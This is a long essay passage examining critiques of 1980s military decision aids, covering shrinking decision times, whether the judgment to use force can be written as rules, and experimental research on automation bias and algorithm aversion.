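DARPA had offered computers as the answer to faster weapons. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied that the problem came partly "from the very technology that is proposed as a solution". Together, the two claims describe a cycle in which faster weapons lead armed forces to use computers, the computers let them act faster, and their opponents then need faster weapons and computers too.

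Nuclear missiles in Europe similarly reduced the time available for decisions. The American Pershing II compared radar images of the ground with a stored map, which let it land within about 30 metres of its target. It would give the Soviets at most 12 minutes of warning. They threatened to adopt launch on warning in response, although their defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that they were adopting it. He later said they had put more missile submarines off the American coasts, which would reduce the Americans' warning time as well. Borning thought the two countries' forces had become so quick to react to each other that they formed a single system.

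Missile defense could shorten decision time further. A laser that needs a few minutes to destroy its targets would give the Soviets a reason to build missiles that burn out in one minute, which would leave even less time for a human to approve the laser's use.

Still, the cycle is only a tendency. The Pershing shortened Soviet decision time both because of how its computer worked and because of where the Americans put it, and governments can choose to put missiles elsewhere. The Strategic Air Command's new instructions after June 1980 show that an organization can decide to slow down. Neither example involved the planning programs that DARPA wanted to give commanders.

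### What happens to the time an aid saves

Defenders reply that those programs would give commanders back time, and FRESH did save the Pacific Fleet's staff many hours. At first glance, that is the opposite of shrinking decision time.

The program gives the admiral more time to think only if his deadline doesn't shrink too much. Suppose his fleet has 24 hours to respond to a change in the enemy's position. If the staff work takes 15 hours, he has 9 hours to think. If the program cuts the work to 1.5 hours, he has 22.5. But if his superiors know how fast the staff now works and want an answer in 6 hours, he has only 4.5 hours, half as much as before the computer arrived. He has more time than before only if the deadline stays above 10.5 hours.

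An aid gives a commander more time to deliberate if it saves more staff time than he loses to an earlier deadline. His superiors may set an earlier deadline, or the enemy may force one, especially if the enemy has a similar aid. A commander may also use the saved time to attack sooner. The Army had good reason to do this because its AirLand Battle doctrine, which gave its name to one of DARPA's projects, told commanders to act faster than the enemy could respond. A quicker plan was valuable to a corps staff partly because it let the corps move before the enemy was ready.

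Using the saved hours to attack sooner can be sensible. An army that attacks early may win with fewer deaths, and an extra day of thought is no use to a general whose enemy has already advanced. But defenders of the decision aids can't then count the same hours as time for reflection. The figures for FRESH show how much staff time the program saved, but not how officers used it.

The second premise therefore holds for a ship under attack by several missiles and for defense against missiles in their boost phase. In both cases, people can usually decide only beforehand, by choosing when a system may fire. The premise doesn't hold for fleet planning, where an admiral has hours and can refuse a recommendation without losing his ship. A faster tempo could reduce those hours, but only a very large reduction would leave him no time to ask a question.

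The harder cases last a few minutes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. The officers of June 1980 had used a similar amount of time well, but they could compare several displays and start the bombers' engines without killing anyone. A captain who thinks an aircraft is about to attack his ship may have no equally harmless precaution to take.

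## Whether the judgment to use force can be written as rules

A captain with no harmless precaution to take has to decide whether the aircraft on his screen is really the kind he has orders to shoot at. The critics called this ability judgment, and they meant recognizing a situation that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. Some critics, above all the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, also meant being accountable for the choice. The two don't always go together, since a panicking gunner may miss such a situation and still face a court-martial, while a very good machine might detect every one without being accountable to anyone.

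The third premise of the charge is that nobody can write the judgment to use force as rules. Trying to write such rules is the easiest way to see the difficulty.

### Closing, descending and not answering

Suppose a navy tells its ships to fire on an aircraft that is closing, descending and not answering. To put this into an expert system, an engineer has to turn the words into conditions that a computer can check. With invented numbers, the rule might be:

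- IF the aircraft's distance from the ship has been falling for 30 seconds,
- AND the aircraft has lost at least 150 metres of height in the last minute,
- AND nobody aboard has replied to three radio warnings,
- THEN fire.

This isn't a stupid rule. An attacker has to come closer, may dive to aim, and has little reason to chat.

Now a small airliner loses all its electrical power. Its pilot heads for the nearest airfield, which is on the coast just behind the ship, so the plane is closing on the ship. It is descending to land, and the pilot doesn't answer because the radio is dead. The ship shoots down the airliner even though the radar works and the program contains no mistakes. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a different kind of error in 1988, when they mistook a climbing airliner for a descending one. Checking for the coded signal that airliners send to identify themselves wouldn't help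 here, because the transmitter has lost power too.

To hold fire, a person would have to notice several things that aren't in the rule. There is an airfield behind the ship, and the plane is on a path to its runway at about 120 knots, which is slow for an attack. Above all, he would have to see that one electrical fault could explain everything he had taken as evidence of an attack.

The engineer may have thought of the three conditions as independent evidence. Suppose that 20 percent of the innocent aircraft in the area are closing at any moment, 20 percent are descending and 5 percent don't answer. If these conditions were unrelated, the share of innocent aircraft meeting all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002, or one in 500. But if the closing aircraft are all coming in to land, they are also the descending ones, and the share is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one in 100. If every silent aircraft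 is also landing, because the fault that silenced it forced it to end its flight early, the share is one in 20.

The engineer can add "AND not on the approach to a runway", but an enemy pilot who learns of this exception will use the approach. The engineer can limit the exception to slow aircraft, but it then fails to protect an airliner that has to come in fast because its flaps are jammed. Neither version protects a rescue helicopter with a broken radio that is coming to collect an injured sailor, because it isn't approaching a runway. Each repair is reasonable but covers only a case that somebody has thought of. The rule also misses an attacker who flies level and answers the radio.

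### Another moonrise

*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, which Thompson wrote with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility, argues that nobody can ever finish this kind of repair. It is about the idea of letting expert systems launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. The title refers to a false alarm that the moonrise caused at an American radar station in Thule, Greenland, on 5 October 1960.

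Thompson assumes, for the sake of argument, that the hardware never fails and that the software does exactly what its designers specified. The designers would still have to describe in advance every circumstance that might affect the decision. Even the designers of a billing program can miss one. Suppose the program subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used, then sends a bill for the difference. If the designers didn't consider customers who have used nothing new, the program will subtract correctly and send those customers bills for £0.00.

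Thompson objects to relying on an expert system when two conditions hold together: the task depends so much on context that nobody can list all the relevant circumstances, and nobody can correct mistakes through the usual cycle of use, failure and modification. Launching missiles on warning meets both conditions, so he concludes that a reliable automatic system for it is impossible, "not now, not in five years, not ever".

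But he doesn't want to keep expert systems out of military decisions. He observes that people used all the complex systems of the time only as advisers, and he accepts this as long as people supervise them effectively. His argument therefore counts against a missile defense that fires by itself, but not against FRESH, whose lists of available ships Navy officers could check. The rule for the ship falls between these cases, because a navy could correct it after shooting down an airliner, but a planeload of people might die before each correction.

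Thompson also concludes too quickly that a fallible system is unreliable. A system with an incomplete list of circumstances will sometimes be wrong, but not necessarily often. If it made one mistake in ten million decisions, it would be fallible but still very reliable. His better point is that nobody could measure the error rate of an automatic launch system, because nobody can test it in a real nuclear attack.

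Could mathematics replace the trial? In the 1980s, computer scientists were learning to prove that small programs were correct, and Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, explained to a symposium on accidental nuclear war in Budapest what such proofs establish. (This is Brian Smith, CPSR's first president.) A proof compares the program with a specification, a formal statement of what the program should achieve. Suppose the specification is:

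Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

The programmer enters 14, hoping for the factors 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. He changes the specification to rule out 1, and the new program returns −1 and −14. Each program can be proved correct against its specification, but neither returns the factors he wanted.

In this example, at least, the programmer can see the mistake. Smith's deeper worry is that the specification and the program both depend on a model, a picture of the world that leaves most things out. Mathematicians can study whether a program fits its model, but there is no comparable theory of whether the model fits the world. The designers of the Thule system left the moon out of their model, and they could have proved their program correct without noticing the omission.

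Simulations have the same weakness, because engineers also build them from models. If the ship's designers test their rule on simulated attackers and simulated airliners with working radios, the rule may get a perfect score.

Smith asks his readers to imagine ordering a refrigerator by specification. It must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. Nobody thinks to add that it mustn't throw things at whoever opens the door. A customer could also put a toaster inside a working refrigerator and complain that it was too warm. A human supplier fills such gaps with common sense. Much later, in a column quoted by egdaylight, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson similarly attributed virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

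These arguments don't apply equally to every task. Smith accepts that models work better where the relevant objects and their properties are regular, as with bacterial infections, warehouse stock or the flight paths of airliners, than where the outcome depends on what people intend. CAPTOR's designers had a regular setting in the deep sea. DARPA's naval system, however, was supposed to rank an enemy's intentions, a task much closer to those Smith thought models handled badly.

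### Would a person do better?

Smith agrees that people make mistakes too, especially when they are frightened. Human thinking also relies on partial models, so he says giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should make us as uneasy as giving the decision to a machine. He suggests negotiating treaties to slow the weapons down. Neither he nor Thompson compares how often people and machines get such decisions wrong.

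The case for human judgment is strongest when a person has time to use it. The officers who dealt with the Thule warning knew things that the radar's designers had not put into its model. By Smith's account, the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The officers also had time to think, and Thompson reports that they took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. An officer with 25 seconds to stop a missile may not have time to consider such facts. If he can only check three conditions and press a button, he is carrying out the same rule as the computer, probably less accurately.

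Designers who want to prove that their system is safe also have a reason to leave people out. Smith points out that nobody can prove much about how an operator will behave, so a system is easier to analyze without one. But without an operator, nobody is there to realize that a warning radar may have detected the moon rather than missiles.

Another reply is that armed forces already use written rules of engagement, which would be useless if nobody could put the decision to fire into rules. Smith answers that soldiers have to interpret their orders. An army may punish a soldier who obeys blindly, and a court-martial can convict him of murdering women and children even if he was following strict orders. A commander can tell a soldier to fire on aircraft showing "hostile intent" and leave him to work out what counts. The engineer has to replace those two words with distances, heights and radio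 calls, and the airliner could be classed as hostile under those criteria.

Written rules can still be useful to a machine. A rule that forbids firing within 5 kilometres of an airfield needs much less judgment than a rule for when to fire, because it doesn't require a computer to recognize an enemy. If the rule blocks a shot the ship needed to take, the result could be disastrous for the crew. But the critics' argument is much stronger against rules that start an attack than against rules that prevent one.

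### Inspecting and correcting the rules

Defenders could also repeat DARPA's point that an expert system can show its reasoning, which a gunner often can't. The philosopher James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) describes MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable. Moor argues that such explanations matter most when people can't easily agree on which decisions were correct. A gambler who keeps picking winning horses doesn't need to explain his choices, but a professor who gives a student a low grade should be able to justify it.

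Only some of the judgments behind a decision to fire can be checked afterward. The wreckage shows whether the aircraft was an airliner, but not whether an enemy fighter would have turned away. Knowing the reasons for the decision would help investigators in both cases, and a computer's record of the rules it used may be more accurate than a gunner's memory.

But a record of the rules a system applied can't include a rule that nobody wrote. For the airliner, it would correctly show that the distance and height were falling and that nobody had replied, but it would omit the airfield because no condition refers to it. A captain who saw the same explanation before the ship fired could ask what else might account for those facts. So the ability to explain is a good argument for an expert system that advises, if its user has time to read the explanation, but a much weaker argument for one that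 fires by itself.

An explanation can also serve to win people over. Athanasiou (2010) reports in *Mind Games*, an essay on artificial intelligence written in the 1980s, that MYCIN's designers had the program use the phrase "you taught me" when it referred to its stored knowledge, to overcome doctors' resistance. A system for managing tank warfare in Europe used the same phrase.

### Weizenbaum's "ought"

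Weizenbaum would have objected even if engineers had found every missing rule. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepts that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some of these may be correct, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes this passage and Weizenbaum's conclusion that the limits on using computers are a matter of what people ought to do.

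Weizenbaum's book distinguishes deciding from choosing. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes it, deciding is a calculation that someone can eventually program, while choosing depends on judgment, which can include emotions and other nonmathematical factors. In Weizenbaum's sense, a ship's computer that spared the airliner would have made the correct decision without choosing to spare anyone.

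In the mid-1980s, Weizenbaum applied his objection to DARPA's program. He imagined the autonomous land vehicle as a large tank that had a computer instead of a crew and was ordered to blast anything that looked a certain way. He called it "a sort of traveling free fire zone", after the areas of Vietnam where American troops could fire at will. His description is closer to the attack vehicles that some Pentagon advisers wanted than to the unarmed machine that Martin Marietta built. He also thought the naval system would make all the important decisions, which DARPA had not proposed.

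Weizenbaum was partly concerned about who would answer for the result. In a 1972 article, quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he warned that humans would no longer be responsible for "what the machine says", and that nobody would have any basis for challenging it. Lemmons's argument about booby traps gives reason to doubt the prediction about blame. The warning also fits MYCIN badly, because a doctor could challenge its rules one at a time. But Weizenbaum knew that people could abandon judgment without a computer. His book quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt on policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated".

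Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on MYCIN, objected that Weizenbaum's view, if pushed to extremes, ranks the worst human decision maker above the best program (*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, 1976). The people on the airliner might prefer that a computer decide whether to fire, rather than a captain who hates the enemy and wants a medal.

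Moor makes a related objection to Weizenbaum's view that a computer would always be an outsider to human concerns. He argues that an outsider with the right information can be competent. A visiting doctor may treat an illness better than anyone in the community, and a computer may know a lot about infections without ever having one. Moor thinks we should test computers to find out how well they decide. He even imagines computers that drive so much more safely than people that it would be right to stop passengers from overriding them.

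That argument works for cars, because millions of ordinary journeys would show how well the computers drove. A navy can't get the same evidence about decisions to fire without fighting many battles. Moor himself insists that people remain responsible for asking how anyone has demonstrated a computer's competence.

He also sets one permanent limit, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that nobody can keep to this limit, because values are inseparable from the way computers make decisions. In the ship's rule, for example, requiring five unanswered warnings instead of three would give strangers more chances to reply, but it would also give an attacker more time to sink the ship. An engineer who enters "three" is deciding how much danger the crew should accept to protect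 strangers, even if he thinks he is only settling a technical detail.

### What a better machine would change

The claim that expert systems lacked common sense was about a particular technology. Smith said artificial intelligence was about as far from a responsible machine as mosquitoes are from flying to the moon, but he did not say such a machine was impossible. Even Weizenbaum limited one version of his conclusion to the present. *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying that people had no way "now" of making computers wise, so they ought not "now" to give them tasks that demanded wisdom. If engineers found a way, this version of his objection would no longer apply.

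Engineers have since found ways to build capable systems without writing down all the rules. In its published constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave, the artificial intelligence company Anthropic says it generally favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", in a passage quoted by the Prindle Institute. A modern model given a chart and the radar track could suggest that the silent aircraft had lost power and was trying to land. Even if the third premise is true and nobody can ever write judgment down as rules, a machine could therefore still recognize the airliner.

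The drawback of this improvement is that a modern language model's reasoning is often hard to follow, as *Judging Computation* points out, whereas the user of a 1980s expert system could read its rules. The defenders can't combine the flexibility of the newer systems with the readable rules of the older ones.

Smith's point about models would still hold for a better machine, because it would still work from an incomplete picture of the world. Thompson's point about second chances would hold too. But neither point shows that a person would do better, and a good enough machine might make fewer mistakes than any captain.

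Weizenbaum's stronger claim, that some decisions are for people however well a machine makes them, doesn't depend on how many mistakes either makes. It still has defenders, such as the philosopher Martin Peterson, who says in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025) that artificial intelligence can mimic human decisions but can't truly make moral choices. But suppose human captains would shoot down three airliners in a long war and a machine only one. Someone who agrees with Weizenbaum must then accept the loss of two more airliners to keep the decision in human hands. They can argue that a person should have to choose to kill and answer for it, and that this matters even when the person chooses badly. That is a serious moral position, though it would be hard to explain to the passengers on those two airliners.

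## Automation bias

The fourth premise of the charge is that people defer to a machine's advice instead of checking it. If so, a navy could agree with Weizenbaum and leave every decision to fire with a captain, yet its captains might still do whatever the computer recommended. Experiments can test this claim about how people behave.

Psychologists call the tendency automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a series of experiments for NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't detect it, and a commission error as following an aid's advice without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. A ship's crew would make an omission error if they missed a missile on the raw radar because the computer hadn't marked it. They would make a commission error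 if they fired at an airliner because the computer had labeled it hostile, even though a timetable on the desk showed a flight due overhead.

Complacency is lax monitoring of a machine, and it often sets in after the machine has worked well for a long time. It can lead to automation bias, but either can occur without the other. A complacent crew will make no errors as long as the computer makes none, and an alert crew may check both the computer and the radar and still believe the computer when it is wrong.

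Justified trust means relying on an aid about as much as its record deserves. If an aid has been right 99 times out of 100, and a captain follows it because he has no better evidence and no time to look for any, he isn't biased, even if the aid is wrong this time. A critic who alleges bias has to show that the captain neglected better evidence he could have checked. Alberdi (2009) warns that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because people miss things for several reasons when they use a computer, and more training won't fix all of them.

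### What researchers knew by 1983

Airlines and factories had already run into these problems when DARPA wrote its plan. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), written for NASA, describes a series of accidents. In one, on a December night in 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet approaching Miami were trying to fix an indicator light while the autopilot flew the plane. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged, or that an altitude alarm had sounded, and the plane descended slowly into the ground.

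Another accident involved a device meant to keep pilots from shutting down the wrong engine after a loss of power. On a small airliner leaving Los Angeles, a broken hose caused the device to disable the right engine, which was working normally. The crew then shut down the left engine by mistake, and the plane came down in the Pacific.

Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Crews expect trouble from equipment that often fails, and they seldom need to catch failures in equipment that hardly ever does. Moderately reliable equipment can seem dependable when it isn't. They also discussed proposals for "smart" warning systems that would rank alarms and hold back the obviously false ones. They asked whether crews would come to rely too much on these systems because the logic was too complex to check. The same question applied to a naval expert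 system with 20,000 rules.

They weren't opposed to automation, though. A device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground had greatly reduced crashes into terrain, even though pilots complained about its false alarms.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, found a more basic problem in industrial plants. A company installs a computer because it makes some decisions better than the operators do, then asks the operators to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task." If the computer weighs more factors and works faster than they can, they can't follow its reasoning as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and they may judge that poorly if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

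Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators lose skills they don't use, and those who only follow advice get no practice in working things out. Some operators who controlled a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that preparation, and neither does a staff officer who receives a finished battle plan.

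In October 1983, the same month as DARPA's plan, the journal *Ergonomics* published Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues' (1983) *Human factors of flight-deck automation*. The paper reported on a workshop held by NASA and the aviation industry, and said it was unclear whether airlines should automate many of the tasks they now could.

DARPA's planners and their critics could therefore have read about the problem, but the main attack on Strategic Computing was based on a different concern. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman feared that clever machines would give policymakers and the public a false sense of security. That is a reason for a country not to buy a system, whatever an operator does with its advice. Borenstein's 1987 example of an operator who presses the "help" button came closer to the problem, but he assumed that people would follow the computer and had no measurements to show it. The experiments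 that gave automation bias its name came in the 1990s, so the fourth premise is stronger today than it was when the critics were writing.

The defenders could also cite the research on cockpits. In a paper written after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Wiener argued that people should take a more active part in control, with the help of decision support systems, instead of just monitoring automatic devices. A pilot who uses a computer's advice to make a choice is at least more involved than one who watches an autopilot.

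### Friend or enemy?

The most direct test of the premise on people in military training took place at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and compared them with 702 civilians who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

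Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser would be right.

The researchers looked for commission errors in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a picture guide. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill in practice rounds, they estimated that cadets changed to a wrong answer in 8.3 percent of the rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, less than half the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent.

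Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human, so the cadets seem to have cared more about signs of reliability. But the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong about half the time. A cadet who believed the description had a good reason to follow the advice, so some of the errors the researchers counted as automation bias may have come from reasonable trust in a false description.

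West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain why they did better, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task itself: they got 77 percent of their practice answers right, against 52 percent for the civilians. And they took the test three years after the civilians, when people had more experience of AI.

The civilians came from a larger sample of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people in this sample changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI was about 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. On these figures, an introductory course in AI might make an officer slightly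 more inclined to follow the computer's advice.

However, changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, because the advice may be right. People changed their answers most often for a human analyst described as well tested, and preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in training.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, co-written by Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, describes another pair of experiments. A total of 558 participants controlled a simulated armed drone. With advice from a robot, they had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill. According to *Study*, UC Merced's account of the research, the advice was random. It still swayed participants, even though the researchers had warned them it could be wrong.

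Random advice hurts anyone who does better than chance. Suppose a person classifies 140 of 200 targets correctly. A random adviser will disagree with him on about 100 of the 200, and he will be right on about 70 of those and wrong on 30. If he gives in on half of these disagreements, he loses 35 correct answers and gains 15. That leaves him with 120 correct answers, and some of the 20 additional mistakes could kill civilians.

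### Instruments that always told the truth

In these tests, people usually made up their minds before they received advice. A real decision aid often gives its advice first, so the user may never form an independent opinion. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied this situation with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* and reported that people without a computer aid outperformed those with a very reliable one.

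Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, and its results are less one-sided. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button.

Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always correct. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

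| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, but they did much worse than the students without it on the events that it failed to announce. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although checking the relevant gauge or the map would have shown that each one was wrong.

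On average, these students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Someone can therefore know that a machine makes mistakes and still fail to look for them. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The aid didn't free the students to concentrate on other work, which is what Cooper had promised DARPA's computers would do for commanders. Students with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult. This is only weak evidence against Cooper's claim, because the task was much simpler than commanding a fleet, but he had treated the benefit as obvious.

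### An aid that is right 95 percent of the time

An aid can reduce the total number of errors and still make its own errors harder to catch. In an invented example, an officer has to classify 1,000 aircraft and would get 150 wrong working alone. An aid that is right 95 percent of the time gives him correct advice on 950 aircraft and wrong advice on 50.

The officer rejects 2 percent of the correct advice, which causes 19 errors. He catches 40 percent of the wrong advice but follows the rest, which causes another 30. His total is now 49 errors, about a third as many as before.

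But if the 50 aircraft that the aid misidentified were no harder to identify than the others, the officer would have misidentified only seven or eight of them by himself. With the aid, he misidentifies 30. The aid has prevented about 100 errors overall, but it has made him four times as likely to be wrong about these 50 aircraft.

The example can be written as a formula. Let *u* be the officer's error rate when he works alone, *f* the share of wrong advice that he follows, and *j* the share of correct advice that he rejects. With an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, his new error rate is:

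0.05*f* + 0.95*j*

The aid reduces his total errors if his new error rate is less than *u*. It makes its own errors harder to catch if *f* is greater than *u*. Both conditions hold in the example, where the new error rate is 0.049, *u* is 0.15 and *f* is 0.6. An expert who erred only 3 percent of the time alone would do worse if he used the aid in the same way, because his error rate would rise to 4.9 percent.

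The officer's checking also barely reduces the number of errors. The aid alone would have made 50 errors, and together they make 49, because he corrects 20 of its mistakes and adds 19 of his own. Skitka's students improved on their aid by a similarly small amount. It was right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it were right on 88.7. These teams did better than the person alone, but only slightly better than the machine alone. If the officer caught 80 percent of the aid's mistakes, the team would make only 29 errors, and there would be a much stronger case for keeping him.

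DARPA's proposed test for the Pilot's Associate would not have detected this problem. The agency planned to compare combat performance with and without the machine, and Skitka's aid would have passed a test like that. To find out whether pilots could catch the associate's mistakes, DARPA would also have had to give the pilots wrong advice on purpose and count how often they followed it.

More reliable aids can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The prototypes of the 1980s were probably too slow and unreliable for officers to trust them that much. An officer on the *Carl Vinson* had little reason to follow a program that couldn't keep up with events, but he might have stopped checking the output of a later version that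 worked.

A navy that cares only about the total number of errors should still buy the aid in the example. It would be strange to accept 100 more mistakes just so the officer could feel fully responsible for them. But the navy shouldn't then assure the public that he will catch the aid's errors, because he will miss most of them.

### People who reject good advice

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice that deserves more trust than one's own judgment. It can also kill people, for example if a captain ignores a correct report that an approaching aircraft is friendly. Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion because, in their account, the crew rejected correct information from the ship's Aegis system.

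Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds, and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, but their totals appear too high for that. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds. An AI gave advice in 44 percent of them, and half of those, about 519, were easy. Random advice would disagree with the first answer in only about 260 of these, but the researchers counted 516. The figures for rejected advice therefore probably include many rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, which makes the figures weak evidence of aversion to AI advice.

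*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites research showing that people may overreact to a single bad recommendation from an algorithm. In the paper's experiment, the researchers warned participants that the AI might miss some images that looked easy to a human, so that one obvious mistake wouldn't destroy their trust.

False alarms have a similar effect. Wiener and Curry compare alarms that have often been false to the boy who cried wolf. In one accident they describe, a ground warning sounded three times while an airliner was approaching the runway much too fast. Company procedures required the crew to act on the warnings, but the captain continued, landed halfway down the runway and ran off the end.

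Even heavy workloads don't always make people defer to a computer. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which operators let a computer handle most assignments when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Borenstein's argument would suggest the opposite. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control.

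The experiments indicate that people often follow wrong advice they could have checked, especially when they have other work to do. But people also reject advice, and sometimes they are right to. These findings count against sweeping versions of the premise, such as the advocacy group ARI's claim, in a policy paper of April 2026, that automation bias, short decision times and the speed of machines "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping".

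### Training and displays

In a second experiment, Skitka's group had 144 students use a similar aid, alone or in pairs, and tried several ways to reduce the errors. Some students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the computer. Some were told during training that they must check each instruction, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

A second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did the word "Verify" or the order to check. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, but still an average of 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. The training did not reduce omission errors.

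The failure of the second crew member is a problem for armed forces, because requiring another person's consent is an obvious safeguard. However, the second student in each pair also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. A second officer with no other duties might catch more mistakes, at least until he became bored.

Another experiment suggests a more promising solution, which is to tell people how often each source is right. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a twin-engine airliner with a computer warning of a fire in engine 1 and gauges showing that engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and tended to follow the more reliable source.

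So when people saw both kinds of evidence together, the bias disappeared. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at other evidence, rather than because they look at it and dismiss it. If that is right, designers can help by showing the main evidence for and against a recommendation next to it. A program that combines several reports into one picture removes this protection, as Borning had feared the warning systems would.

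But a display with too much evidence is hard to use, as Cummings and colleagues had found with missile displays, so designers have to leave something out. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* treats the choice of how much to automate as a social and ethical matter as well as a technical one. This seems right for lethal decisions, because a designer who removes a contradictory radar report to make the screen easier to read may be removing the captain's only reason to hold fire.

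Written explanations help only partly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), they worked better than other kinds of explanation for participants who already had experience with AI. With written explanations, these participants corrected their wrong answers in 51.1 percent of the cases where the AI could have helped them do so, but they also gave in to wrong advice 36.9 percent of the time. DARPA's promise that expert systems would explain their reasoning therefore didn't ensure that users would spot bad reasoning.

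Bainbridge thought that if an operator had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed he could follow, even if this was less efficient. An armed force that bought a computer for its speed might be reluctant to slow it down. Bainbridge also mentions a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer.

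Professional pilots also show automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. Telling them they would be held accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that the feeling made them careful, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

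The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs of trouble that had never appeared. An officer who fired on a computer's advice might therefore sincerely tell an inquiry that he had checked the evidence.

### From the laboratory to a warship

No one in these experiments could die or kill anyone. An officer afraid of hitting a friendly aircraft might check more carefully than a student does, but he might also be afraid of losing the ship and fire as soon as the computer recommended it. In Skitka's engine story, students made much the same choices whether the nearest airport was close or far away, but their own lives didn't depend on the engine.

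Experiments are also short, and the machines in them fail often. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of advice to clinicians treating severe injuries, three of the twelve recommendations were wrong. The researchers needed enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that the clinicians would stop trusting the system. A fielded weapon system might give good advice for months before its first serious mistake, and by then its crew would probably be less alert than people who had seen several mistakes in an hour.

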